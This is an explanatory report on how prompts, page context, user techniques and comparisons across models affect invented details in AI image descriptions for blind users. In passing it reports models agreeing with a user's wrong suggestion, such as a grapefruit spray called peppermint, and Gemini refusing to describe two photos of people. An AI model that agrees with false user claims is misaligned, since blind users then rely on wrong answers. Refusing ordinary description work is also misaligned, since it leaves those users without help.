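The text around a photo can clarify what the photo shows. *Alt-Text with Context* (Srivatsan, Florez and colleagues, 2023) includes a picture from Twitter that looks like a stack of books, but the text of the post makes clear that the stack is made up of election flyers. A developer can add such text to the prompt, but the model may then describe things that are in the text and not in the picture.

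For an image on a web page, the context might be the page's title and address, the nearby paragraphs, the caption or any existing alt text. A photo from someone's phone has no page around it, but the app can tell the model what the user wants to know. In their diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that some people wanted guidance, such as how to prepare a food, while others wanted to find a person or object or get a sense of their surroundings. If the user hasn't stated an aim, the app can guess it from questions others have asked about similar photos.

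Context helps the model choose what to mention. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues paired each of 18 images with three Wikipedia articles and asked people to write descriptions to suit the article. One image, of a church spire, went with articles about roofs, building materials and Christian crosses, which call for different details. Blind and sighted people then rated the descriptions, and their ratings for quality closely followed their ratings for relevance, according to Stanford HAI's *Creating a More Accessible Internet* (2022).

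Context also affects what the model calls things. If a post mentions flyers, the model is more likely to write "flyers" in its description. This helps if the photo shows flyers but causes an invented detail if it shows books.

### Questions that other users asked

Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People Visual Questions*, tested whether past questions can help a model anticipate new ones. They took the 600 pairs of VizWiz photos and questions that Huh and colleagues had used to test abstention, put 500 in a searchable collection and kept 100 for the test. After they removed unsuitable questions, such as one about which ocean has the most hurricanes, 491 pairs remained in the collection and 92 in the test set.

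For each test photo, the software found the four most similar photos in the collection and added their questions to the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro then described the test photo without receiving the question the user had asked about it. For comparison, it also described each photo without the four questions. Both versions used a system prompt adapted from Be My AI's and asked for a brief but detailed description of what the user most likely needed. The version with questions also told the model to ignore them if they conflicted with the image and describe the most prominent features instead.

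| | With past questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Description answered the user's real question | 70 of 92 (76.1%) | 58 of 92 (63.0%) |
| Labellers preferred this description | 50 of 92 (54.3%) | 19 of 92 (20.7%) |

The labellers had no preference in the other 23 cases. These figures come from the paper's results tables, and its introduction gives slightly different ones.

The first row, which the researchers call "accuracy", does not measure hallucination. A description could answer the user's question and still invent something else, or fail to answer it without inventing anything. The gain may therefore come from choosing more useful details rather than from reading the photos better.

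One photo showed a thermostat set to 75 degrees. The description generated with past questions gave the setting as about 77, and the one generated without them gave it as about 73. Past questions can make a model more likely to report a temperature, but they add no information about what the display shows.

Past questions can also contain false assumptions, like those in the section on wordings that make a model invent. For a photo of a tube of hair cream, one retrieved question was about the usage instructions on "this shampoo bottle". Gemini correctly called the product hair cream and added that the usage instructions were not visible, which is useful to someone who can turn the tube over. The instruction to ignore conflicting questions may have helped, but the researchers did not test the prompt without it.

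Three members of the research team labelled 30 cases independently and agreed on criteria, and two of them labelled the other 62. The labellers knew what each user had asked, and the paper does not mention hiding which description came from which prompt, so their expectations may have influenced the results. They preferred the version without past questions mainly when it gave a broader description, for example by mentioning more problems with the photo's quality. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably included the VizWiz photos.

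### Text from the surrounding web page

Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024), in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, built a browser extension that describes an image using the page around it. When they first gave GPT-4V the page's raw text or code, it tended to repeat that text. For a news photo, for example, it summarised the article instead of describing the picture.

They therefore had the software filter the text in several steps. It scores each piece of text by how close it is to the image and how well it matches what the image shows. GPT-4V then picks out words for visible things and discards any whose object is not in the picture. It writes the description from the image and the remaining words, replacing people's names with letters and restoring the names at the end.

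To check for hallucinations, Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel took 24 images from shopping sites, news sites, social media and blogs. GPT-4V wrote a short and a long description of each image in three ways: from the image alone, with the page's full code, and with the filtered text. This produced 144 descriptions with 708 sentences. Two researchers who did not know which method had produced each description marked a sentence inaccurate if it contained anything without visual evidence.

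The share of accurate sentences was similar for all three methods, so context did not noticeably increase hallucination. But the researchers counted faulty sentences rather than invented details, so a sentence with three errors counted the same as one with a single error. With about 236 sentences per method, the test could easily have missed a modest difference, such as 10% versus 15%.

Some unsupported interpretations got past the filtering. One photo showed the singer Billie Eilish holding Grammy awards, beside a post about her "brand transformation". According to the context-aware description, the gleam of the awards symbolised this transformation and her rise to global fame. The description from the image alone also included an unsupported interpretation, that she felt pride and accomplishment, but its claims were less specific.

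Twelve blind people then compared descriptions made from the image alone with descriptions that also used filtered page text. They preferred the ones with context 76% of the time for images the researchers had chosen, and for 16 of the 24 images participants chose themselves. They liked hearing "Himalayas" instead of "mountain range", and details of a sofa for sale instead of details of the room around it.

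They also found the versions with context more believable, rating them 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 for the versions without it. One participant trusted them more because some of the details were also on the page. But the model had received those details from the page, so the match did not confirm that the image showed them. If a shop puts the wrong photo beside a product, a description that repeats the shop's text could make the mistake harder to notice. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel likewise warn that errors taken from the page may be easier to believe.

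### A small test by practitioners

The accessibility company TetraLogical tried a simpler method that any author of alt text could copy. Abbott (2025) gave five models four photos for *Can generative AI write contextual text descriptions?* Each model received each photo once alone and once with a paragraph about where it would appear. Each prompt asked for 10 to 20 words of alt text. The table shows some of the 40 results.

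| Photo | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of the Statue of Liberty in Las Vegas | Gemini described the real statue | Gemini called it a replica |
| Protesters in Thailand giving a three-finger salute | Only ChatGPT named the gesture | All four models that answered named it |
| Building in New York used in the sitcom *Friends* | Claude described a red and blue café | Claude called the café "Central Perk" |
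| The same replica statue | MiniCPM-V described a statue and a roller coaster | MiniCPM-V added the Brooklyn Bridge |
| One smiling person | Llama described two people | Llama still described two people |

The two errors that appeared only with context have different causes. The bridge in MiniCPM-V's description came from the paragraph, which mentions it among the hotel's attractions. None of the other nine descriptions of that photo included it. The paragraph given to Claude named *Friends* but not Central Perk, the show's fictional café. The show's name was enough to make the café's name likely, just as tea bags made "kettle" likely in the kitchen. Checking the context for false statements would not have prevented this error.

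Abbott concludes that context usually produces more focused descriptions but that a person must still check them. The test is too small to show how often context helps or harms. Each model described each photo only once per prompt, and Gemini refused to describe the two photos of people.

### When the text and the image disagree

Web pages sometimes have outdated captions or photos that don't match the text, so researchers have also tested models with text that contradicts the image. *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models in November. The table shows the share of answers that matched the image. The prompts for the last column also told the model to answer from the image.

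| Model | Image only | With agreeing text | With conflicting text | Conflicting text and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.4% | 94.5% | 47.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.4% | 94.5% | 32.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.8% | 95.9% | 33.5% | 38.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.5% | 94.0% | 30.1% | 41.9% |

Text that agreed with the image raised the scores, but it contained the answer, so the models could have copied it without interpreting the image any better. Scores fell when the text conflicted with the image, and telling the models to follow the image reversed only part of that drop.

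Blur made text that contradicted the image far more harmful. With the strongest blur, Qwen3-VL still answered 65.1% of questions correctly from the image alone, but only 3.2% when it also received contradictory text. Context is therefore most likely to override the image when a photo is blurred, which is when a blind user may most need help.

Larger commercial models can have the same problem. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) paired each of 499 AI-generated pictures of odd scenes with a false sentence describing a more normal scene. One picture showed salt going into coffee, while the sentence mentioned sugar. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 gave the answer that matched the picture.

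| What GPT-5.1 received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Picture and question only | 26.3% |
| False text as well, with an instruction to prioritise the picture | 7.9% |
| False text, with an instruction to ignore it if it conflicts | 57.3% |
| False text, with an instruction to list the visual evidence and the text's claims separately | 73.5% |
| Picture without the text, then a second request to compare the resulting description with the text | 84.2% |

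The scores are low partly because the questions were misleading. Many asked what is typical, such as what people use to sweeten coffee, for which "sugar" is a sensible answer. The more successful prompts also told the model to answer about the specific picture, which probably explains some of their advantage.

A fairer comparison is between two versions in which the model first described the picture and then compared its description with the text. GPT-5.1 scored 63.7% when it had the false text while describing the picture, and 84.2% when it did not. But Kimi-K2.5 did better with the text in both steps. When a different AI wrote the false sentences, three of the four models tested did better with everything in one prompt.

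### A rule for adding context

A cautious rule is to describe something as shown only if it is visible in the image. The context can help the model choose which visible details to mention and what to call them. The description should give the source of any other information it includes.

Suppose a news page has a photo of a woman in a grey suit at a microphone, with a caption identifying her as the health minister, Ana Ruiz, opening a hospital. The description "Health minister Ana Ruiz opens a new hospital" presents information from the caption as if it were visible in the photo. A better description is "A woman in a grey suit speaks at a microphone. According to the caption, she is Ana Ruiz, opening a hospital." If the page has the wrong photo, the listener still knows what the photo shows.

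These lines continue the example prompt from the earlier sections and are also untested:

11. The text after the image comes from the web page. It may be wrong or about something else.
12. First, list the visible details that matter to the page's topic or the user's aim.
13. Separately, list what the page text claims about the image.
14. Write the description from the first list. Use a more specific term from the page only if the image supports it.
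15. If you add a name or fact from the second list, begin with "According to the page". Mention any conflict with the image.

The app should have the model return the lists separately from the description, so the user hears only the description. For images where a mistake could do harm, the developer could use two requests and leave the page text out of the first. Lai and Huang found that this took about one and a half times as long.

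Line 11 assumes that the app places the page text after the image. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that one model, Phi-3.5, relied more on the text when it came before the image. It also found that text relevant to the question misled models more than unrelated text did, so a caption from a similar product may do more harm than an advertisement.

A prompt should state the user's purpose without assuming something that may be false. "The user wants to know whether their keys are on the table" allows the model to answer yes or no, but "Describe where the user's keys are on the table" assumes the keys are there.

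Alt text needs a different version of line 15. A screen reader will read the caption aloud anyway, so the alt text doesn't need to repeat it. The prompt can tell the model to use the page to decide which visible details matter, and to leave out facts that only the page supports.

A test of these lines should run each image once with its own page text, once with text from a similar page, and once with none. The labeller should first check every claim against the image alone, then use the page text to find the source of any unsupported claims. A fact taken from the page but presented as visible counts as an invented detail, even if it is true. If the model attributes a fact to the page, the labeller should check that the page contains it. Text from the similar page may change which details the model chooses, but it should not make the model describe objects that aren't in the image.

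## What the prompts of existing tools say, and what users add

The prompts of a few image description tools are public. They contain many instructions about style and format, but hardly any about guessing.

### The Be My AI prompt

In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025) published a system prompt for Be My AI, which they adapted for their experiment with past users' questions. The prompt has 14 short instructions, followed by a sentence telling the model to describe the first picture. Be My Eyes may have changed the prompt since.

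Half of the instructions govern style. The model must not introduce itself, put its replies in quotation marks, give them titles, or use the symbols that format headings and formulas. It should put list items on separate lines and begin the first description with a noun phrase, which avoids openings like "This image shows". These instructions make the text easier to listen to, because speech software may read stray symbols aloud, but they have no obvious effect on accuracy.

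Five other instructions matter more:

- The model is "assisting a blind person in a chat". Mentioning blindness tended to lengthen descriptions in DAISY's test, and the Be My AI prompt sets no length limit to counter this.
- The model may describe adult content. This prevents some needless refusals without pushing the model to describe things it can't make out.
- If the user asks, the model must transcribe text verbatim. People need exact wording from a label, but "must" makes no exception for blurred letters, and demands like this often raised the hallucination rate in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. A safer line would be "Transcribe the readable text exactly, and say which parts you cannot read."
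- If the model can't solve the problem at first, it may ask for more details or a new picture. This gives it an alternative to inventing an answer, but it doesn't have to explain what was wrong with the first photo.
- If the model isn't sure its answer is correct, it must suggest the "Call a volunteer" button. This is the prompt's best safeguard, but it works only when the model treats the answer as doubtful.

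The Be My Eyes prompt has no instruction against guessing. The omission may be deliberate, because tests of such instructions have had mixed results, and Be My Eyes could have tried one and dropped it. The case for adding a length limit is stronger.

An app may behave in ways its prompt doesn't mention. According to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the app cannot identify people in pictures, and users should not rely on it for medicines or dosages. The published prompt mentions neither faces nor medicines. The model's training or other software may prevent it from identifying people, but the advice about medicines may appear only on the help page, where users are unlikely to see it when they are checking a pill bottle.

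### Prompts for writing alt text

Fido, a DAISY Consortium tool, adds alt text to images in e-books and office documents. Its default prompt, reproduced in the consortium's *Recipe for Success*, asks for "concise and descriptive alt text" and shows the model two sample captions of about 20 words each. One describes a woman cooking in a kitchen, and the other a man at a desk with books and a coffee mug.

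With this prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash described a cookbook photo in 26 words, as fried egg in toast with cutlery, a coffee maker and a cup. The article's author called this factually correct but flat, and rewrote the prompt to ask for "warm, indulgent, and inviting language". The new description had 77 words, although the prompt still asked for concise text. It included a "fragrant, savory note", which a photo cannot show.

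The new prompt also affected pictures that weren't of food. Gemini described a QR code as "a delectable digital morsel" that would lead to more recipes, but the codes in the book accompany links to videos. The author then had Fido sort the images by type and wrote a separate prompt for each type. Some of these prompts give the model a way to avoid inventing things. For book covers, it should give the subtitle, author and publisher only "if present", and for logos, it can briefly describe what it sees if it can't identify the brand.

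Examples in a prompt can also cause errors, because the model may copy them into its description. The prompt for pictures of baking steps contained a sample description of three steps, and Gemini's description of a six-step picture began by repeating all three word for word. The repeated text may be accurate if the sample was based on that same picture, but we can't tell whether the model read the picture or copied the prompt. If it copied the sample's red spatula into a description of another picture, that detail could be false. Developers who use examples should test them on pictures that don't match and search the output for phrases from the examples.

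Equalify Reflow, a University of Illinois Chicago tool for PDF course materials, has the model first sort each image as decorative, simple or complex. Decorative images get no alt text, so a sorting mistake can hide an image from the listener. Alt text for other images is limited to 300 characters, or roughly 50 words. For complex images, the tool has the model state the conclusion the reader should draw, which is useful when a chart is clear but encourages guessing when it isn't.

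The model must also rate its confidence as high, medium or low. The software could send low-confidence images to a person, although a model's rating of its own confidence is only a rough guide. The prompt tells the model to choose "low" if an image is unreadable, but doesn't specify what the alt text should then contain.

The prompt in the University of Florida's *Alternative Text* has the model write a short alt text and a longer description. Both must be factual and avoid subjective language, but the longer one must also be "vivid" and cover all visual elements. Before answering, the model has to check that it has asked for any missing context, kept the alt text short and covered everything visible. The last check guards against omissions, but the model doesn't have to check whether it has described anything that isn't in the image.

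In the *Wolverine Describer* prompt, Gaspar, of the University of Michigan-Flint, tells the model to write short, medium and long versions of every description. A sighted author can choose the one that suits the page. But if the model writes the short version first, a mistake in it can carry over into the other two. Gaspar also tells the model to identify emotions and settings, which a picture often doesn't make clear.

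| | Be My AI | Fido (default) | Equalify Reflow | Florida | Michigan-Flint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | None | None, but two short examples | 300 characters | Two sentences for alt text, 500 words for the whole response | None, but three lengths |
| Ban on guessing | None | None | None | Partial: "factual", not subjective | None |
| Text in the image | Verbatim if the user asks | No instruction | No general rule, but examples include labels and figures | Verbatim, in its own section | Identify any text |
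| People | No instruction | Examples mention "a woman" and "a man" | No instruction | No instruction | Identify actions and emotions |
| Doubt | Ask for a new photo or suggest a volunteer | No instruction | Confidence rating | Ask how the image will be used, but nothing about unclear images | No instruction |

The four alt text prompts don't tell the model what to do when it is unsure. That is partly excusable, because an author can catch the model's mistakes. But the author has to read every draft, which is a lot of work for a book like the cookbook, which had 317 images.

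### Prompts that are not public

Most commercial prompts are private. In the National Federation of the Blind's *AI prompt engineering*, a podcast episode recorded when Gemini 2.0 was current, presenter Jonathan Mosen calls them part of the apps' "secret sauce". Microsoft's Seeing AI, Google's Guided Vision and Be My Eyes Workplace, a product for blind employees that Be My Eyes (2026) announced in February, appear to have no published prompts.

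Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about rich image descriptions* explains how the company evaluated the descriptions in Narrator, the screen reader built into Windows. Microsoft used a test set of photos, charts, screenshots and app interfaces, and measures such as accuracy and completeness. It also warns that maps, flags and religious symbols may be misinterpreted. This information helps users judge the feature, but without seeing the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether a mistake comes from the instructions or from the model.

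Some safeguards aren't in a prompt at all, such as the fixed "Could be" that the software added in the test version of NVDA.

### What experienced users add

Users who can't change an app's system prompt can still put instructions in their own messages. Mosen says that adding "I'm blind, give me a detailed description" makes a huge difference with Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. ChatGPT's live video mode told him the temperature on a thermostat only after he said that he was blind and needed detail. Most apps made for blind people gave it without being asked. Adding such a sentence can keep a description from leaving out something important, but it also tends to make the description longer.

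Mosen also suggests asking "are you sure?" In a demonstration, ChatGPT identified his microphone as a Shure SM7B. He said this was wrong and told it to try again, and it correctly named a Heil PR 40. He didn't suggest an answer, so the model couldn't have just repeated his. But he knew which microphone he owned. Someone who didn't know would have had no reason to reject the first answer, or to trust the second one more.

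With the thermostat, he sometimes told the apps what he thought the buttons did. That can produce the right answer if the user is right, but a model may also accept a wrong suggestion, as ChatGPT did when a user asked whether a grapefruit spray was peppermint.

### Five techniques in daily use

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues taught 11 blind people to steer Be My AI. In the lab, participants used the app for five tasks, including finding an exit door, reading the nutrition facts on a soup box and locating their keys or another personal item. They then used it in daily life for ten days, kept diaries of their interactions and discussed the results in an interview. The study covers 418 interactions, 55 from the lab and 363 from the diaries.

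Participants wrote a median of 10 words per diary interaction, and the app replied with a median of 160. The difference is partly due to the app's design, since it describes the first photo before the user can ask anything. Six participants objected to having to listen to a long description before asking the question they already had in mind.

The researchers adapted the five techniques from methods for prompting text models.

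| Technique | Example | Use in the lab | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the answer | "Helpful" or "Not helpful" | 10 of 11 practised it | 6 used it a little |
| Ask for a style | "Less detail" | 6 tried it | 6 used it, mostly to get shorter answers |
| State a purpose | "I want to gain muscle. Is this a good option of food?" | 9 practised it | 8 expressed a preference for it in the interviews |
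| Give a reason | "I only care about finding the soup box" | 5 tried it | Rare, except for one participant |
| Describe the object | "Find my keys with a keychain that is green" | 10 practised it | In 6.6% of diary interactions |

Most often, people used none of these techniques and just asked a question. One participant compared it to googling and said the techniques didn't come naturally. People kept the techniques that resembled ordinary conversation, such as stating a purpose or asking for less detail. Nine participants also divided tasks into smaller questions, for example asking about the colour and texture of dough instead of whether it was ready.

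Rating an answer was easy but not very informative. One participant asked what "helpful" would refer to, and another chose "helpful" even though the app's answers alone hadn't led her to the door. Describing an object was popular in the lab but hard at home, because people often didn't know what their things looked like, including one woman who couldn't describe her own keychain.

None of the five techniques involves asking the model to be more accurate, but some could affect how much it invents. Asking for less detail reduces the number of claims the model makes. "Find my keys with a keychain that is green" assumes that the keys are in the photo, unlike "Are my keys in this photo? They have a green keychain."

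Participants also came up with their own methods. One told the app that her next photo would show her hand touching a bottle, and asked which way to move her hand. Another said she needed to know what was around an object because she was blind, and the app then described nearby objects more fully. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suggest that mentioning blindness changed the response, but the published prompt already contains that information. If that prompt was in use at the time, her request for information about nearby objects is a more likely cause.

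### Preferences that the app did not remember

Be My AI did not carry preferences from one conversation to the next. The researchers told participants this, but asked them to use the techniques as if the app did. One woman wanted to hear about colour and marbling whenever she photographed meat, and had to ask each time. Another participant found that the app retained his purpose when he added more photos to the same conversation, which saved him time.

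People's preferences varied too much for one fixed prompt to suit them all. One man who had lost his sight later in life wanted exact shades of blue, while a woman blind from birth wanted broad colour categories. Several people wanted locations relative to their body, their hand or a familiar object, because "top left of the image" meant little to them. Preferences also changed with the situation, and one participant liked the idea of a "hurry" button that would shorten the answer to "no stain, it's good to go".

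Some tools already give users more control. A 2024 forum post, *NVDA addon*, describes an add-on that lets users edit the system prompt and save a standard text to send with images. According to Mosen, Envision's Ally can remember a user's dietary preferences and pick out suitable dishes on a menu. But he doubted that ChatGPT's memory affected its image descriptions, because he got more detail when he repeated his request with the picture. An app that stores preferences should therefore add them to the prompt for every photo.

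Stored preferences should also be conditional, as in "If the photo shows raw meat, describe its colour and any visible marbling", because the app will send them with photos of other things too.

### More control, but not necessarily more accuracy

Participants reported that 286 of the 363 diary interactions gave them what they needed within a few turns. They used the most prompting techniques in 24 long conversations, which had a median of 10.5 turns and mixed results. People probably tried the techniques after simple questions had failed, so these results don't show that the techniques caused the trouble. But techniques take effort, and participants used them slightly less often when they were in a hurry (46% of interactions, compared with 54%), which is when a shorter answer would help most.

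Extra photos were often more useful than extra instructions. They resolved 66% of cases where the needed information was missing or unreadable. But the app gave generic advice on taking them, such as telling users to hold the camera steady when the problem was that the object was partly outside the frame. One woman asked how to improve her photos of bottles and tried many angles and distances, but never got a clear picture.

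Control also affected users' trust, sometimes in ways the evidence doesn't support. One participant called dividing a task into smaller questions "the only way" to be sure an answer was completely correct. Separate questions can expose some mistakes, but the model can misread the same label each time. Another participant trusted text on packages because she believed the app wouldn't invent information. A third recognized an error when the app gave February 2024 as the expiry date on a bag of salad, because the salad couldn't be that old. Some people accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which were harder to check.

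An app told one man that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90, and he asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?" The app agreed, correctly, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues point out that it may have done so without checking the photo again. He could have questioned the first price without suggesting another by asking the app to "read the price again, one digit at a time."

The study did not measure how often each technique led to invented details. Participants reported whether they had reached their goal, and someone who believed a false answer could have counted it as a success. The researchers have released 408 of the interactions, most with their photos and replies intact, so others could label them for invented details. But comparing interactions with and without a technique would be misleading, because people tended to use techniques on harder tasks. A fair test would use the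 same photos and questions with and without each technique.

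## Catching the invented details that remain

Even a well-tested prompt leaves some invented details in the descriptions. Many blind people look for them by running the same photo through two or more apps and comparing the results, which software can partly automate.

### Comparing nine descriptions

Chen, Iyer and Pavel built a tool for this and tested it in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). The tool sends an image and a question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each, and gets back nine descriptions. It can reword the question between runs, but the researchers kept the wording fixed because rewording alone can change the answer. For example, Gemini said some clothes didn't really match, but called them "a fairly standard casual combination" when asked whether they went well with each other.

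Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then splits the nine descriptions into single facts, groups facts about the same thing and writes two texts. The first is a merged description that keeps every claim and joins conflicting ones with "or", as in a coffee table with "a marble or glass or wood top". The second is a short summary of where the models' descriptions agree, where they conflict and which claims come from only one model.

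Of the fifteen participants, nine were totally blind and six had some light perception. All had used AI image descriptions before. The researchers picked nine images they expected to cause trouble: charts and maps, poor photos, and subjective questions such as whether a room's decoration fits together. Each person heard three images with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the two merged texts. They had up to four minutes per image to flag anything that was incorrect, impossible to verify from the image, or merely an opinion. The researchers checked these flags against the images.

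| | One description | List of nine | Merged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Unverifiable claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average flags per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

In the paper's main result, participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged texts as with a single description. That figure includes opinions and false alarms, but leaving them out hardly changes it. Participants caught 91 invented details (incorrect or unverifiable claims) with the merged texts and 18 with a single description. False alarms rose much less, from 5 to 13.

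However, nine descriptions contain more invented details than one description does, so participants also had more to find. The study counted only what they flagged, so it can't show what share of the errors they missed.

People who saw only one description had little evidence for judging its accuracy. More than half of their flags were for missing detail, and others were for hedged wording. One participant trusted the description of a chart about alcohol references on Taylor Swift's albums because it never used words like "perhaps", although that image produced some of the most factual errors. When people saw several descriptions, about 95% of their flags were based on inconsistencies between them. But one participant distrusted a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the models' descriptions included it. A tool should therefore treat a contradiction as a stronger warning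 than a detail that appears only once.

The drop in reliability ratings was reasonable because the images were chosen to be difficult. The same presentation might make people doubt accurate descriptions of clear photos, but the study did not test this.

Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best. Thirteen found the list of nine descriptions too much to take in, since they had to remember each one while listening to the next. The participants disagreed about how the tool should indicate support for a claim. Five preferred counts for each model, four preferred percentages, two preferred phrases such as "poorly supported", and four preferred no indication.

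When participants could try their own images, 14 of the 18 they chose involved serious consequences, such as health information or the path of a tornado. That suggests offering the comparison for such images instead of running it on every photo, because generating nine descriptions and merging them takes more time and money than generating one. The merging model can also make mistakes, such as dropping a disagreement, so a developer should check some of its texts against the original descriptions.

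### Three descriptions of a medicine box

Suppose a photo shows a box of paracetamol, a painkiller. The front reads "1000 mg", "20 tablets" and "for pain and fever", and the expiry date is March 2027. The strength and the date are blurred, and the dosing instructions are on the back. Three models describe the photo:

1. "A box of paracetamol 500 mg, 20 tablets. It expires in August 2027."
2. "A box of paracetamol 500 mg for pain and fever. It contains 20 tablets and expires in March 2027."
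3. "A box of paracetamol 500 mg with 30 tablets. Take two every six hours. It expires in August 2027."

| Detail | First | Second | Third | Result of comparison | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Paracetamol | Paracetamol | Paracetamol | Agreed | Paracetamol |
| Strength | 500 mg | 500 mg | 500 mg | Agreed | 1000 mg |
| Tablets | 20 | 20 | 30 | Disputed | 20 |
| Expiry | August 2027 | March 2027 | August 2027 | Disputed | March 2027 |
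| Use | None given | Pain and fever | None given | Mentioned once | Pain and fever |
| Dose | None given | None given | Two every six hours | Mentioned once | Not in the photo |

The app could then report: "All three descriptions give paracetamol 500 mg. They disagree on whether there are 20 or 30 tablets and whether the expiry date is March or August 2027. Only one gives a use, which is pain and fever, and only one gives a dose. Check the dose before taking any."

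This warns the listener about the date, whereas a majority vote would have announced August, so the tool should report disagreements instead of settling them by vote. The comparison can't show which of the two details that appear only once is on the box and which is invented. It also misses the most dangerous error, because all three models made it. They gave the strength as 500 mg, which is very common for these tablets, but each tablet is 1000 mg. Someone who takes two expecting 1000 mg would get 2000 mg.

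### Why agreement is not proof

Models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of text and pictures, so they can make the same guess when the evidence is weak. When Garg and colleagues tested product photos, three of the four models identified the half-visible Sprite Zero as Pepsi, so a majority vote would have supported the wrong answer.

Suppose three models each misread the strength on 10% of labels. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 1 label in 1,000. But if half of each model's errors come from blurred labels that all three misread in the same way, they will agree on a wrong strength on about 50 labels in 1,000.

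Running one model several times gives even weaker evidence. In the coffee table example, GPT-4o described the top as marble in all three runs, while Claude described it as glass in all three. If the top is made of one material, at least one model made the same mistake every time, and a tool that ran only that model would have found perfect agreement.

The DAISY Consortium likewise found that repeating a request to the same service changed little. Gemini mostly reworded its description, though the second version was sometimes more accurate. ChatGPT changed a few words, and Claude varied in how much it described. The test used textbook pictures, and blurred photos may produce more variation. Even then, repeating a request mainly exposes details that change between runs, and it will not reveal an error that the model makes every time.

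Comparing descriptions from different models can reveal errors that repeated runs of one model miss. In the DAISY Consortium's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence*, several tools gave very different descriptions of one image, and one of them invented a sunset over a calm ocean. All the tools sounded equally confident, but a listener who heard the other descriptions would have had reason to doubt the sunset. It helps to check which company's model each app uses, because two apps may run on closely related models. Be My AI, for example, uses a model from OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT.

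Picture Smart, a feature of the Windows screen reader JAWS, lets users compare image descriptions from two services. In *Picture Smart Challenges*, a page on the JAWS maker's website, Jones (2024) advises users to treat big differences as a sign that one or both descriptions are wrong. They can also run the feature again on the same image. The listener has to find the differences, as participants did with the list of nine, but two descriptions are easier to remember.

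Jones also suggests checking a description against what the user already knows. One description of a concert photo had the crowd singing along, but he knew that the band was playing an instrumental. This check can catch an error that both services share. For example, both could easily add seagulls to a beach that has none, which Jones gives as a typical hallucination and attributes to the many beach pictures with birds in the training data. When accuracy is critical, he recommends asking someone who can see both the image and the description, and he warns users never to rely on the feature alone for medical information.

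### How blind people check for themselves

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the United States in September and October 2023 about how they deal with errors. All 26 used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, so many of the errors came from older software that reads text or names objects.

Some errors involved layout. When one participant tried to follow a brownie recipe on a box, the app mixed in lines from the nutrition table. Another got the text of forms without any mention of the checkboxes and blank spaces to fill in. The software also handled some languages and cultures badly. It couldn't read Korean, and it described the Apsara (a Cambodian dancer) on one person's T-shirt as an animal.

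The participants checked descriptions in several ways, and these examples show how differently the checks could turn out.

| Check | What the AI described | What the person found |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | Brands of drink in a familiar bar | The bar did not sell them |
| Touch | An ice pop or ice cream bar | The package felt like corn on the cob |
| Trying it out | The number of an office phone | A call reached the school counsellor |
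| A second app | A clock in one app, a hat in the other | No answer |
| A sighted person | A vending machine in a staff room | There was one |

Most of these checks bring in evidence that the AI did not have. A user can recognize corn on the cob by touch even if the photo is bad, and calling a phone number tests it directly. The second app had only pictures to work from, and the user ended up with two answers and no way to choose between them. Checking can also show that a doubted description was right, as it did with the vending machine. The participant had doubted the description because none of the other schools they had worked in had such a machine.

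Participants in the study by Chen, Iyer and Pavel also retook photos. Unlike a second run on the same picture, a new angle can reveal a hidden word or remove a reflection. But if both photos are blurred, the model may misread them in the same way.

Checking takes time and effort, and people do it only if something makes them suspicious. One participant spent about six minutes looking for the barcode on a drink from a Mexican shop, and then the app didn't recognise the product. Some asked family members or passing acquaintances to confirm details as small as the colour of a shirt, so they still depended on sighted people for help the app was supposed to provide. Others avoided using AI for tasks where they couldn't check the result, such as looking for stains on clothes or finding something they had dropped, and so lost much of the tool's benefit.

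Correcting the app didn't always help. Be My AI called one participant's white cane a hiking pole, even after the participant asked whether it was a white cane. The participant with the wrong phone number got an apology and hoped such feedback would improve the system. Another pointed out that writing feedback takes energy and a separate keyboard, and wanted developers to pay for it. Developers therefore can't rely on users to find and report most errors.

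### Helping the user take a better photo

The tool can prevent some errors before the model receives a photo. In the product test by Garg and colleagues, accuracy differed much more between good and poor photos than it does with most changes to a prompt.

Participants in the study by Alharbi and colleagues found existing camera guidance hard to use. Seeing AI announced which edges of a page were in view, but users had to work out which way to move the phone and how far. One participant compared this to a game. Participants preferred the directions from human interpreters at Aira, a paid service, who told them to move left or closer to the screen, for example. One suggested that the app could tell users to rotate a bottle when the words run around its side.

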